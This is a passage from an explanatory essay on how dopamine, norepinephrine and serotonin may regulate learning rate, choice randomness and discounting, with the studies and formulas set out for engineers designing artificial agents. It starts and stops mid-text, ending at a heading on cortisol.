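Here ΔQ is the difference in value between the options, k converts that difference into a drift rate, and *a* is the distance between the thresholds. The formula is the softmax rule for two options with a temperature of 1/(k·a). If a study records only which option people choose, it cannot distinguish a threshold that is 10% lower from a temperature that is 11% higher. Response times can distinguish them, because a lower threshold also makes decisions faster. The softmax rule has a similar ambiguity, because a drug that doubles the value of every option changes choices in the same way as one that halves the temperature. Some of the apparent disagreement about whether dopamine controls motivation,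 exploration or caution may come from fitting different models to similar behaviour.

### What a designer can use

The prediction error is the easiest of these signals to build, since an agent with a value estimate can compute it exactly from the formula. Engineers did not need the brain for this, because the learning rule dates from the early 1980s and Schultz and colleagues later used it to interpret the recordings. The newer findings suggest other features an engineer could add, such as a spread of optimistic and pessimistic estimates, a separate signal for habits, or a learning rate that grows with the time since the last reward of the same kind. All of these act through learning, so they have no effect once the weights are frozen. If a frozen agent has a value estimate, a regulator could still average its prediction errors to measure how well things are going, but it would have to act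 on a setting that does not work through learning.

An agent can act faster, choose more randomly or spend less time on each decision without learning anything, so these settings would still work at runtime, but their link to dopamine is disputed. The biology does not establish which of them a "dopamine" variable should control, or even whether it should raise or lower temperature (the randomness of choice). A designer would do better to name the setting itself and test it on its own merits. It also helps to check whether settings are equivalent before giving them separate regulators. In a simple learner, for example, doubling the gain on the error and halving the learning rate cancel out exactly.

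## What does norepinephrine control?

The brain gets most of its norepinephrine, or noradrenaline, from the locus coeruleus. In *An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function*, Aston-Jones and Cohen (2005) estimate that it has about 16,000 cells on each side of the human brain, somewhat below the estimate of 50,000 given earlier. They describe it as the only source of norepinephrine for the cerebral cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. The striatum, where dopamine has its best-studied effects, is one of the few regions the locus coeruleus does not reach.

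Three influential accounts of these cells date from 2005. In one, norepinephrine shifts an animal between sticking with a task and exploring alternatives. In another, it signals that the rules of the environment may have changed, which should speed up learning. In the third, it breaks up the brain's current pattern of activity so that a new one can form. The accounts overlap, but they would lead an engineer to build three different regulators: one that adjusts temperature, one that adjusts the learning rate, and one that triggers a restart.

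### Adaptive gain

Gain is how steeply a cell's output responds to its input. In the model that Aston-Jones and Cohen use, a unit with net input x has the activity

activity = 1 / (1 + exp(−g·x))

where g is the gain. At a gain of 1, an input of 1 produces an activity of 0.73 and an input of −1 produces 0.27. At a gain of 3, the figures are 0.95 and 0.05. Norepinephrine raises the gain, so it sharpens the contrast between signals that are already present.

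The theory distinguishes two modes of firing. In the phasic mode, the cells fire at a moderate background rate and add a burst when the animal responds to something relevant to its task. In the tonic mode, the background rate is higher and the bursts shrink or disappear. *The emerging role of norepinephrine in cognitive dysfunctions of Parkinson's disease* gives typical rates of 2 to 5 spikes a second for the background and 8 to 10 within a burst.

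Much of the evidence comes from monkeys that had to release a lever when they saw a target shape, which appeared on 20% of trials, and hold on when they saw a similar one. Cells in the locus coeruleus fired a burst about 100 milliseconds after the target appeared, some 200 milliseconds before the monkey let go. Their impulses take 60 to 70 milliseconds to reach the frontal cortex, so the norepinephrine could arrive in time to affect that response. In a task with two levers, the burst came about 230 milliseconds before the movement, however long the monkey took to decide. There was no burst when the monkey saw the cue but did not respond. Infrequent distractors did not produce bursts either, so rarity alone was not enough to cause them.

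When the background rate was high, the monkeys made more false alarms, were worse at telling targets from distractors, and looked at the screen to start a trial less often. Aston-Jones and Cohen argue that this is useful in the long run, because an animal that disengages from a task can find a better one. They propose that two frontal regions, the anterior cingulate and orbitofrontal cortices, track the task's rewards and drawbacks and push the locus coeruleus into the tonic mode when the net benefit stays low.

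Preliminary experiments suggest that the firing itself affects performance. In one unusually distractible monkey, infusing clonidine into the locus coeruleus lowered the background rate, restored the bursts and reduced errors. Infusing pilocarpine raised the background rate and disrupted monkeys that had been performing without errors. But the lever task gave the monkeys nothing better to find, so these results show distraction without establishing whether it amounts to exploration.

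### Expected and unexpected uncertainty

*Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (Yu and Dayan, 2005) starts instead from uncertainty, and assigns expected uncertainty to acetylcholine and unexpected uncertainty to norepinephrine. Someone who checks the weather forecast every morning knows that it is sometimes wrong, which is expected uncertainty. If the forecast suddenly becomes much less reliable, perhaps because of El Niño, the person faces unexpected uncertainty.

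They illustrate the theory with a task in which several coloured arrows appear before a target. Arrows of one colour predict the target's side with a fixed reliability, and the rest are irrelevant. The experimenter occasionally changes the useful colour and its reliability without warning. The model follows one colour at a time. Its acetylcholine signal, ACh, is the estimated probability that this colour points the wrong way, and its norepinephrine signal, NE, is the probability that it is following the wrong colour. The model gives the arrow a weight of (1 − ACh)(1 − NE), so an increase in either signal reduces the weight. For an arrow estimated to be wrong 30% of the time, the weight is 0.7 when NE is 0 and 0.14 when NE is 0.8.

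The signals compete when the target appears on the wrong side. If the useful colour is still the same, this happens with probability ACh. If it has changed, the old colour is irrelevant and points the wrong way half the time. A change is therefore the better explanation when

0.5 × NE > ACh × (1 − NE),  or  NE > ACh / (0.5 + ACh)

If an arrow is normally wrong 1% of the time, one miss is enough for the model to infer a change when its estimated probability of a change was already above 2%. If the arrow is normally wrong 30% of the time, that probability must already be above 37.5%.

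This explains why reducing both chemicals in their simulations did less harm than reducing either one alone. Take the arrow that is wrong 30% of the time. Halving ACh lowers the threshold to about 23%, so the model detects changes that have not happened. Halving NE means the true suspicion must reach 75% before the model reacts, so it keeps following the old colour. Halving both gives a threshold of about 46%, much closer to normal. Yu and Dayan point to a parallel in animals, where lowering norepinephrine with clonidine relieved learning and memory problems caused by damage to the acetylcholine system.

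Other evidence comes from tasks that involve only one kind of uncertainty. When a cue has a fixed reliability, nicotine, which mimics acetylcholine, makes animals rely on it less, and scopolamine, which blocks acetylcholine, makes them rely on it more. When the correct route through a maze switched from depending on location to depending on visual cues, rats given idazoxan, a drug that raises norepinephrine, learned the new rule sooner than rats given saline. Yu and Dayan reproduced this in their model by raising NE by 10%. They add that more norepinephrine should not improve learning in general, because being quick to suspect changes is a handicap when nothing has changed.

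### From uncertainty to a learning rate

The arrow task requires a yes-or-no decision about whether the rules have changed. An agent that estimates a quantity, such as the average payoff of a lever, must instead determine how far one surprising outcome should move its estimate. The simplest Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for tracking a quantity from noisy measurements, calculates this exactly.

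Call the estimate V, and let P be the variance that expresses the agent's uncertainty about it. Individual payoffs vary around the true average with variance R. After a payoff r, the agent moves its estimate by a fraction α of the error, r − V. The new estimate then contains a share 1 − α of the old mistake and a share α of the noise in the payoff. If these are independent, its expected squared error is

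(1 − α)²P + α²R

This is smallest when (1 − α)P = αR, which gives

α = P / (P + R)

With P equal to 1 and R equal to 4, the learning rate is 0.2, and a payoff 5 above the estimate raises it by 1. If the agent suspects that the lever has changed and P rises to 4, the learning rate becomes 0.5 and the same payoff raises the estimate by 2.5. If P stays at 1 and the noise, R, rises to 16, the learning rate falls to 0.06. The agent should therefore learn faster when it is less certain of its estimate and more slowly when outcomes are noisier. Lee and colleagues use the same ratio in their agent, with disagreement within an ensemble in place of P.

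The agent has to convert its suspicion, which is a probability, into P, which is a variance. Suppose it sees a 20% chance that the lever has changed. The payoff's variance around the old estimate is 1 if the lever has not changed and 16 if it has, so the combined variance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 16 = 4.

The basic filter cannot detect a change, because its P shrinks with every outcome, from 1 to 0.8 in this example, however surprising the outcome was. The agent therefore needs a separate detector that compares each error with the expected size of errors. With P at 1 and R at 4, errors have a standard deviation of about 2.2, so an error of 10 is strong evidence of a change. If R were 100, the same error would be about one standard deviation and very weak evidence. In Yu and Dayan's theory, norepinephrine serves as the detector's output. The signal can be brief, because once P has jumped to 4, the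 learning rate declines over the next outcomes without further signaling, from 0.5 to 0.33, 0.25 and then 0.2.

### Where acetylcholine fits

Acetylcholine does not correspond neatly to either term in this formula. Yu and Dayan use it both for ignorance, which shrinks with experience, and for randomness in the task, which does not, and they acknowledge that the two play different roles. In the Kalman filter, ignorance belongs in P and randomness in R. An agent could not use a signal that combined them to determine whether to learn faster or slower. Doya's proposal that acetylcholine raises the learning rate fits only if acetylcholine represents ignorance. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by following a later theory, in which acetylcholine reflects the balance between uncertainty within a context and uncertainty about which context applies.

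Acetylcholine may also do different jobs in different places. In the striatum it comes mainly from local cells that fire steadily and then pause for a few hundred milliseconds around a reward. *A cholinergic feedback circuit to regulate striatal population uncertainty* (Franklin and Frank, 2015) models this pause as a window in which dopamine can change the strength of connections. In the model, when the choice is uncertain, cells for rival actions are active together, and they inhibit the local cells and lengthen the pause.

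Their network learned which of two responses was rewarded 80% of the time, and the odds reversed halfway through. With long fixed pauses, it reached higher final accuracy but adapted more slowly after the reversal than with short ones. When uncertainty controlled the pause, the network could tune itself. In this model, a local fall in acetylcholine controls learning, which is very different from a brain-wide rise that signals unreliable cues.

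### Network reset

*Network reset* (Bouret and Sara, 2005) takes its model from crustaceans, in which neuromodulators abruptly interrupt neural network activity and regroup the cells into new networks that produce different behaviour. Bouret and Sara propose that bursts from the locus coeruleus have a similar effect in mammals when an animal has to change what it is doing. In *Norepinephrine and Neural Interrupts*, Dayan and Yu (2005) make a related proposal, extending their uncertainty theory from slow changes in norepinephrine to bursts.

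On this view, a burst ends the current state, whereas in adaptive gain it helps the animal carry out its current task. The monkey recordings cannot show which view is right, because every target required the animal to switch from waiting to acting. A burst could have supported the new action, ended the waiting, or both.

| Account | If norepinephrine rises | If it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive gain | stronger bursts improve performance; a higher background makes behaviour more variable | bursts fade and the animal becomes drowsy if the background is very low |
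| Unexpected uncertainty | the animal gives up an old rule sooner | it keeps following the old rule |
| Network reset | bursts speed up a change of behaviour | the change takes longer |

Some human evidence favours a reset. Avery and Krichmar describe a study in which stress reorganised activity across the brain, and a drug that blocks norepinephrine's receptors weakened the effect. *Explore or reset* (2019) measured pupil width, which correlates with activity in the locus coeruleus, and reports that people's pupils widened briefly when they chose to switch between mental work and leisure, in either direction. Adaptive gain would suggest a difference between leaving a task and returning to it. However, the pupil is only an indirect measure, and its meaning is still disputed. *Pupil size response within direct and random exploration and exploitation behaviors* (2026) concludes that pupil size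 reflects the value of exerting control.

### Changing norepinephrine in rats

The most direct test of norepinephrine's link to random choice is in *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues, 2014). Rats chose between a left and a right port while a computer tried to predict their choices from their past behaviour. They could earn a reward only when the prediction was wrong, so choosing at random would earn one half the time. The rats still relied on patterns against a moderately strong computer opponent, but their choices became nearly random against the strongest one.

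Tervo and colleagues then secretly changed the game so that one sequence, such as left-left-right, always earned a reward. A rat choosing at random would earn a reward on about 16% of trials, and one that repeated the sequence perfectly on 33%. In some rats, the researchers had used a virus to put artificial receptors into cells of the locus coeruleus. A drug infused into the anterior cingulate cortex acted on these receptors to raise or lower norepinephrine release there.

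| Previous opponent | Norepinephrine in the anterior cingulate | Rats | Reward rate in the third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | normal | 8 | 23.8% |
| Moderate | raised | 5 | 12.7% |
| Strongest | normal | 16 | 14.5% |
| Strongest | lowered | 5 | 22.2% |

Raising norepinephrine stopped rats from discovering the sequence, and lowering it restored the ability in rats that had lost it. The rats in the second row later learned a different sequence normally when they did not receive the drug. Lowering dopamine input to the same region did not restore learning.

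Norepinephrine also affected behaviour that the rats had already learned. In three rats that knew the sequence, stimulating the same inputs with light cut the reward rate from 25% to 19%. But when five rats played against the moderate computer, raising norepinephrine increased their reward rate from 41% to 48%, which a general impairment would not have done. The rate rose because random choice works well in that game.

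These results fit the idea that high norepinephrine makes an animal rely less on what it has learned, but they don't fit well with the idea that it speeds up new learning. The duration of the increase may explain this. In Yu and Dayan's simulation, the model goes ten trials without a new hypothesis each time it detects a change. A signal that stayed high for a whole session might keep an animal in that state, whereas a brief one would let it form a new hypothesis. Tervo and colleagues did not compare brief and sustained increases in a way that would test this.

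The effect also depends on where norepinephrine changes. In *The Projection-Specific Noradrenergic Modulation of Perseverative Spatial Behavior in Adult Male Rats*, Kabanova, Fedorov and Eschenko (2024) moved the rewards in a maze without warning. Rats with less norepinephrine in the anterior cingulate kept returning to empty arms, as both the uncertainty theory and Tervo's results would predict. Reducing norepinephrine throughout the brain instead made rats less likely to persist. Neither change affected how fast the rats learned, although Kabanova and colleagues caution that the virus reached only some of the cells. If the finding holds, a single number for the whole brain's norepinephrine would not predict whether rats become more or less persistent.

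### Changing norepinephrine in people

In *The Computational, Pharmacological, and Physiological Determinants of Sensory Learning under Uncertainty*, Lawson, Bisby and colleagues (2021) gave 40 volunteers either a placebo or 40 milligrams of propranolol, which blocks one class of norepinephrine receptor. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had received the drug. The volunteers heard a high or low tone, then said whether a picture showed a face or a house. The tone predicted the picture, but the odds changed over time, and some pictures were blurred by visual noise.

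People on propranolol relied more on their expectations when the picture was noisy. In a learning model fitted to their reaction times, they updated their beliefs about the tones more slowly (p = 0.04). The parameter for how quickly the odds seemed to be changing, which is closer to unexpected uncertainty, was also lower, but not significantly (p = 0.14). On placebo, people's pupils widened when the link between tone and picture surprised them, and propranolol weakened this response. Average reaction times were the same in both groups, so drowsiness is an unlikely explanation. The drug also slowed the heart and lowered blood pressure, and effects on the body may have contributed.

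Raising norepinephrine has less consistent effects. *Adaptive learning from outcome contingencies in eating-disorder risk groups* summarises an experiment by Jepma and colleagues with atomoxetine, which slows the removal of norepinephrine after its release. After the odds changed, the drug increased the learning rate in people whose rate was initially low and reduced it in the others. A regulator that added norepinephrine to raise the learning rate would therefore have worked in only some of these people.

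### Why the sign changes

Doya linked norepinephrine to less random choice, while Lee and colleagues linked it to more random choice. Both links are consistent with norepinephrine raising gain, because the effect on randomness depends on when the gain rises.

Suppose an animal responds whenever the activity of a response unit exceeds 0.8. A target gives the unit an input of 1.2, and noise gives it 0.5. At a gain of 1, the activities are 0.77 and 0.62, so the animal responds to neither. If a burst raises the gain to 3 only when a target appears, the target produces an activity of 0.97 and the noise still produces 0.62, so the animal responds only to the target. If the gain is always 3, the noise produces an activity of 0.82 and the animal responds to that too.

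Aston-Jones and Cohen describe a computer model that shows how the same cells could produce both patterns. It contains 250 simulated locus coeruleus cells with weak electrical connections. When the connections are stronger, the cells average out their random firing and respond together in a burst. When they are weaker, the background rate rises and the response to a target shrinks. The two patterns are probably the ends of a continuum. Avery and Krichmar note that bursts disappear when background firing is too low or too high.

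Increasing the gain in a softmax rule cannot reproduce the tonic effect, because scaling up every option's value only lowers the effective temperature. The tonic effect arises because the brain also amplifies noise and irrelevant inputs before choosing. An engineer who wants both effects therefore needs two signals: a brief one that lowers the temperature when the agent commits to an action, and a slow one that raises it when the current approach stops working.

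Tervo and colleagues suggest that norepinephrine makes choice more random in a different way. Each choice combines the output of the animal's internal model with a fixed bias towards one side, and norepinephrine reduces the model's weight. With a weight of 0.5 and no bias, the better of two options is chosen at most 75% of the time, however large its advantage. A softmax at a temperature of 0.5 picks an option worth 5 less than the other only about once in 22,000 choices. For an agent that could do serious damage, raising the temperature is therefore safer than reducing the weight of what it has learned, if its value estimates are right.

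### What is firm enough to build on

The learning-rate formula is the safest part to use, because it follows from its assumptions and does not depend on the biology. To apply it, a designer needs to measure uncertainty about the estimate, noise in the outcomes, and evidence of a change beyond that noise. These are hard to separate in practice, since a few bad outcomes can look like a change and a gradual change can look like noise. Yu and Dayan also note that the boundary between expected and unexpected uncertainty shifts with experience, because an agent that has seen many changes comes to expect them.

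The best-supported biological claim is that norepinephrine in the anterior cingulate cortex weakens the influence of learned behaviour on choice. The evidence is causal, from experiments that both raised and lowered norepinephrine, but it comes from small groups of rats. The evidence that norepinephrine raises the learning rate is weaker. Idazoxan helped rats learn a new rule sooner, and propranolol slowed learning in people, which both support the claim. But atomoxetine had mixed effects, Tervo's rats failed to learn when norepinephrine rose in the anterior cingulate, and Kabanova and colleagues found no change in the rate of learning.

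Tying the learning rate and the randomness of choice to one "norepinephrine" variable would therefore be a mistake. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploratory state in which arousal, sensory gain and learning rates all rise together, but Tervo's rats chose more randomly and stopped learning. A detector of unexpected change can feed both settings through separate formulas, which a designer can test one at a time. In a frozen policy or a language model with fixed weights, only the formula for randomness could have any effect.

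## What does serotonin control?

Researchers have proposed more functions for serotonin than for any other neuromodulator. In Doya's scheme, it sets the discount factor, so an animal with more serotonin gives more weight to distant rewards. Others have proposed that it opposes dopamine, inhibits action, adjusts the learning rate or signals how good the animal's situation is. *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (Daw, Kakade and Dayan, 2002) calls serotonin the "most mysterious" of the main neuromodulators from a computational point of view.

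Forebrain serotonin comes from two clusters of cells in the brainstem. The dorsal raphe nucleus projects to regions that also receive dopamine, such as the striatum and amygdala. The median raphe nucleus projects to the hippocampus and septum, which receive little dopamine. Most of the animal experiments below recorded or stimulated dorsal raphe cells. Drugs given to people reach both systems, so human and animal results may differ.

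### How far ahead to look

Suppose an animal can have 4 units of food now or 10 units in five steps. If its discount factor is γ, it should be indifferent when 10γ⁵ = 4, which gives γ ≈ 0.83, and it should wait if γ is higher. If serotonin raises γ, an animal or person with less serotonin should take the smaller reward more often.

Researchers can test this in people by changing their diet. The body makes serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid it gets only from food. As Avery and Krichmar explain, volunteers eat little protein for a short time and then take a drink containing other amino acids but no tryptophan, which temporarily lowers their serotonin. In several such experiments, volunteers became more likely to choose a small immediate reward over a larger delayed one. Destroying serotonin inputs to the forebrain also makes animals discount delayed rewards more steeply.

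*Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest human evidence, pooling 39 serotonin studies and 68 dopamine studies in healthy volunteers. Raising serotonin reduced reward discounting by 0.35 standard deviations (95% interval 0.02 to 0.67), and raising dopamine reduced it by 0.08. The serotonin result supports Doya, although its interval almost reaches zero and the analysis assumes that lowering serotonin has the opposite effect to raising it.

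Mkrtchian and colleagues suggest that dopamine makes the reward seem larger while serotonin makes the penalty for waiting seem smaller. A smaller penalty differs from a higher discount factor, but this one choice cannot separate the two explanations, because a fixed penalty of 1.2 units per step again makes the 10 units of food worth 4 after five steps. Doubling the later reward to 20 units would separate them, because the reward would lose 12 units over the delay with a discount factor of 0.83 but still only 6 with a fixed penalty.

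### Why an animal waits

In experiments led by Katsuhiko and Kayoko Miyazaki in Kenji Doya's group at OIST, mice had to keep their noses in a port until food arrived. They waited longer when the researchers activated their dorsal raphe serotonin cells with light. *Reward probability and timing uncertainty alter the effect of dorsal raphe serotonin neurons on patience* (Miyazaki and colleagues, 2018) reviews recordings in which 79% of the cells classed as serotonergic by their firing pattern were steadily active while animals waited. The figure was 90% among cells identified more reliably, by a genetic label that makes them respond to light.

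The 2018 experiment then varied how likely the food was. Activating the cells made mice wait longer on trials without food if food came 75% of the time, but not if it came 50% or 25% of the time. The effect was also larger when the mice could not predict the moment of delivery. Miyazaki and colleagues explain both results by proposing that serotonin raises the animal's confidence that food will come. Let p be the probability of food on a trial, and S the probability that food, if it is coming, has not arrived yet. After an unrewarded wait, the chance that food is still on its way is

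pS / (pS + 1 − p)

If p is 0.75 and S has fallen to 0.2, the chance is 38%. Tripling the animal's prior odds of food raises it to 64%. If p is 0.25, the same boost raises the chance from 6% to only 17%. If food always arrives at exactly three seconds, S drops to zero at that moment, so no amount of confidence can justify waiting longer. The formula predicts a weak effect at low probabilities rather than none, but the direction is right in both cases.

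A higher discount factor should have lengthened waiting at all three probabilities, since it makes any delayed reward worth more. Pure inhibition of movement should have too.

| If serotonin | the animal waits longer because | and it should also |
|---|---|---|
| raises the discount factor | later rewards count for more | prefer larger, later rewards even when it is free to move around |
| inhibits action | leaving is an action | wait when food is unlikely, and respond slowly when acting pays |
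| raises expected reward | it thinks food is still coming | give up as usual when food is unlikely or clearly overdue |

The inhibition account is older than the waiting experiments. Daw and colleagues trace it to studies in which animals had to withhold a response, for instance by not pressing a food lever while a signal warned that pressing would also bring a shock. Most of these studies involved punishment, so they cannot show whether serotonin inhibits action in general or only when something bad may happen. Models of the narrower version add a bias to the value of acting:

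weight of acting = Q(act) + κV(s)

V(*s*) is the value of the situation and κ sets the strength of the bias. Suppose acting is better than staying still by 0.3, but the situation is threatening and has a value of −1. If κ is 0.5, the bias subtracts 0.5 from the advantage of acting, so the animal freezes although it ought to act. In the six studies that compared the same people on and off a serotonin drug, Mkrtchian and colleagues found that more serotonin strengthened this kind of bias by 0.36 standard deviations. But the bias cannot explain patience for food, because V(*s*) is then positive and it favours action.

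Evidence that serotonin inhibits action in general is weak in people. In *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*, Guitart-Masip, Economides and colleagues (2013) tested volunteers on a task that separated acting from holding back and reward from punishment. Citalopram, an antidepressant that slows the removal of serotonin, made people more inclined to act, whether the outcome at stake was reward or punishment. A single dose may have the opposite effect to long-term treatment, but the result is still the opposite of what we would expect if serotonin generally inhibited action.

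### An opponent to dopamine

Daw and colleagues began with a gap in the usual theory of dopamine. Most learning experiments consist of separate trials, whereas life goes on without a break, and an endless sum of undiscounted rewards has no finite value. Discounting is one remedy. Another is to measure every reward against the long-run average reward per step, r̄, which changes the prediction error to

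δ = r − r̄ + V(s′) − V(s)

The agent updates the average slowly, with a small rate ω:

r̄ ← ωr + (1 − ω)r̄

"Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine" (2002) proposes that bursts and dips of dopamine carry the fast part of the reward prediction error, while the background level of serotonin carries r̄, the long-run average reward. Because r̄ is subtracted when computing the error, serotonin works against dopamine even though a higher level of serotonin signals a higher average reward.

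The model reproduces the way people get used to a reward and are upset when it stops. For example, a hungry person might start to receive a piece of cereal, worth 1, at every step. The first piece produces an error of 1, and the person is delighted. With ω at 0.1, r̄ has climbed to 0.65 after ten pieces, so the next one produces an error of only 0.35, and the person is getting used to the cereal. If the cereal stops at that point instead, the error is −0.65 and then fades, and the person is upset for a while.

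Daw and colleagues added a mirror image for punishment, which they called speculative. In it, bursts of serotonin signal punishment prediction errors, and the background level of dopamine tracks the average punishment. Each chemical may also carry a little of the other's signal. In one version of the model, an unexpected reward of 1 raises dopamine by 0.8 and lowers serotonin by 0.2, while the absence of an expected reward of 1 raises serotonin by 0.8 and lowers dopamine by 0.2.

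Theorists later changed the slow part of this scheme. Niv and colleagues proposed that the background level of dopamine represents the average reward, and *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes a proposal by Cools and colleagues that the background level of serotonin represents the average punishment, which slows an animal down. Background serotonin therefore represents average reward in one version of the opponent theory and average punishment in another.

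Recordings link serotonin cells more to reward than to punishment. In *Serotonergic neurons signal reward and punishment on multiple timescales* (2015), 23 identified serotonin cells in mice fired most for cues that predicted reward, less for neutral cues and least for cues that predicted punishment. *Serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus encode reward signals* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2016) reports that sugar, food, sex and social contact all activated the cells, while bitter quinine and foot shocks did not. A punishment error signal would not produce either result. Drug studies in people suggest the opposite. Mkrtchian and colleagues found that serotonin improved learning from punishment by 0.32 standard deviations and had no clear effect on learning from reward.

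The most direct test of whether dopamine and serotonin oppose each other is an experiment by Daniel Cardozo Pinto, Robert Malenka and colleagues, published in *Nature* in November 2024. They engineered mice whose dopamine and serotonin cells could be controlled independently with light. The Transmitter's *Dopamine ‘gas pedal’ and serotonin ‘brake’ team up to accelerate learning* describes the results. When a mouse consumed a reward, dopamine release rose and serotonin release fell in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the ventral striatum. Blunting the dopamine response or stimulating the serotonin cells weakened learning about a reward, and doing both at once abolished it. Mice also preferred a corner of the room where dopamine rose and serotonin fell in a neighbouring part of the nucleus accumbens over corners where only one of the two changed.

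The fall in serotonin matches the fast, speculative half of the 2002 model, in which an unexpected reward lowers serotonin slightly. Peter Dayan told The Transmitter that the experiment "partially recapitulates" that proposal and raises many new questions. The mice that failed to learn also drank less sugar water, so the manipulation may have made them enjoy the reward less rather than learn less from it.

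Serotonin and dopamine could also oppose each other in the nucleus accumbens if, as Li found, rewards activate serotonin cells, provided that serotonin cells projecting to different places behave differently. Malenka doubts that his team has found a general principle. Ilana Witten, a neuroscientist at Princeton, points out that serotonin prevents bursts in the lateral habenula, a region that suppresses dopamine cells, so its effect on that region should increase dopamine activity. Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology reports that Cardozo Pinto and colleagues have since identified a pathway through which the two chemicals produce their opposite effects.

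Other recent work in mice also finds that serotonin's effect depends on where and when it acts. *Serotonergic control of valence processing in amygdalo-striaterminalis circuits* (2026) reports that activating serotonin inputs to the central amygdala during a stimulus made good and bad harder to tell apart from the activity of cells there, but easier once the stimulus had ended. *The Serotonin 1B Receptor Modulates Striatal Activity Differentially Based on Behavioral Context* (Ng, Sharma and Nautiyal, 2026) reports that removing one type of serotonin receptor affected striatal cells differently in different behavioural contexts.

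### How fast to learn

Grossman, Bari and Cohen (2022), in *Serotonin neurons modulate learning rate through uncertainty*, assign serotonin a role that other theorists give to norepinephrine. Their model keeps a running average, E, of the size of recent prediction errors, which represents expected uncertainty. It treats the excess of the latest error over this average as unexpected uncertainty:

U = |δ| − E

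A high U makes the animal learn faster from disappointing outcomes. If errors usually have a size of 0.4, an error of −0.9 gives a U of 0.5, and learning speeds up. If errors usually have a size of 0.8, the same error gives a U of 0.1, and the learning rate changes little.

Mice in the experiment chose between two water spouts whose rewards changed without warning. The activity of their serotonin cells tracked both kinds of uncertainty. When the researchers temporarily silenced the cells, the mice's learning changed as the model predicted for an animal that could no longer adjust its learning rate.

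A separate experiment increased serotonin activity instead. *An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards apparent after long intertrial intervals* (Iigaya, Fonseca and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed data from four mice whose serotonin cells responded to light and four ordinary littermates. One port gave water with a probability of 40% and the other with 10%, and these probabilities swapped after each block of 50 to 150 trials. In each block, visits to one port also triggered one second of light. The mice did not prefer or avoid that port, which suggests that the stimulation was neither a reward nor a punishment.

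Stimulation showed an effect once the researchers separated the mice's choices by the length of the pause before them. After a short pause, the mice mostly repeated a choice that had just been rewarded and switched after one that had not. After a pause of more than about seven seconds, their choices reflected dozens of earlier outcomes. Stimulation influenced only the choices made after these long pauses, and a model in which it raised the learning rate fitted them best.

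One alternative model, in which stimulation made the reward seem larger, fitted less well. The two models differ when no water comes. Suppose a port has a value of 0.4 and the learning rate is 0.1. Without a reward, the value falls to 0.36. Magnifying the reward doesn't change this, because the reward is zero, but doubling the learning rate makes the value fall to 0.32.

Two observations weaken this result. On trials without stimulation, the mice with light-sensitive cells learned more slowly than their littermates, and stimulation only brought them up to the normal rate. The genetic change or the long-term effects of repeated stimulation may have slowed them. Long pauses were also most common near the end of a session, when the mice had drunk a lot of water.

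### A signal of value and change

*A prospective code for value in the serotonin system* (Harkin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the puzzle that pain, pleasure and surprise can all activate serotonin cells. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa-led research team deciphering what serotonin is saying inside our brains* presents the theory as a unifying account. A reviewer of the follow-up paper, *Extracting Value Coding Features from Individual Serotonin Neurons*, describes the code as value with slow negative feedback, which comes to roughly a compressed value plus its rate of change. In symbols,

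signal = V − k × (recent average of the signal)

If k is 1, a cue that raises the value from 0 to 1 makes the signal jump to 1 and then settle at 0.5. With the same k, a mouse waiting for a shock might have a value of −1 and a signal that has settled at −0.5. When the shock ends, the value returns to 0 and the signal jumps to 0.5 before it fades. The cells fire after something bad because the animal's prospects have improved.

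Harkin and colleagues tested the theory on recordings that Grossman's team had made in a simpler task, in which an odour predicted water with a probability of 20%, 50% or 80%. Grossman's team had interpreted the activity as a signal of uncertainty, but Harkin and colleagues found that value explained it better. The task helps to separate these explanations because outcomes are equally uncertain at 20% and 80%, but the value is four times higher at 80%.

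The follow-up paper analyzed the 37 recorded cells individually and estimated that about 48% tracked value, 42% thirst and 10% neither, with wide margins of error on each figure. Another reviewer objected that thirst was measured only by counting the water consumed, which is hard to separate from reward history. On average, the cells' estimate of value reflected about the last 125 trials, or 10 to 20 minutes. The mice's licking tracked more recent rewards, and thirst accounted for most of the slow changes in licking.

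The follow-up paper calculates value between trials as a running average of past rewards, using the same equation that Daw and colleagues used for r̄. On this slow timescale, with ω at about 1/125, the two values are identical. These recordings therefore also support the 2002 proposal that the background level of serotonin tracks average reward.

It is less clear how the rest of the brain uses such a signal. In the 2002 model, a higher average means that an animal loses more with each second it waits, so stimulating serotonin cells should make mice less patient. Instead, it makes them more patient. If the signal acts as an estimate of what lies ahead, the mice should wait longer, but they should also come to prefer the port where they receive stimulation, and Iigaya's mice did not.

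### Is there enough to build a regulator?

Lee and colleagues left serotonin out of their 2024 agent because they found "insufficient convergent evidence" for any single interpretation. They also saw no good theory of what makes serotonin levels rise and fall. Harkin's theory now provides an explanation, and an agent with a value estimate could compute the signal from the formula above. The pooled drug studies have also strengthened the case that serotonin affects discounting. But nobody has connected this effect to Harkin's account of what drives serotonin by showing how a signal of value should change the discount factor.

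The obvious way to combine them, having a regulator raise γ whenever the agent's value estimate rises, is unstable. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the value of a steady reward, and the higher value makes the regulator raise γ again, until γ reaches its upper limit even though the rewards have not changed. Using the average reward r̄ instead avoids this loop, because r̄ does not depend on γ. The designer must still choose whether a higher r̄ should raise or lower γ. An agent in rich surroundings forgoes more reward by waiting, which argues for a shorter horizon, but the waiting experiments suggest a longer one. Lee's judgement still holds for an agent that needs a single serotonin rule.

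In some engineered agents, "serotonin" is just a name for caution, usually a setting that gives more weight to bad outcomes. The drug studies give little support for this use. Mkrtchian and colleagues found no clear effect of serotonin on people's attitude to risk, whereas dopamine increased risk-taking once they had removed outlying studies. Patience is also different from caution, because the discount factor doesn't affect a choice between a safe and a risky reward that arrive at the same time. Learning more from punishment can make an agent cautious by pulling its estimates below the true average, but only while it is still learning. A risk setting may still be useful in a trained agent, but its designer will have to justify it by how the agent performs.

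## Does cortisol set a threshold for risk?

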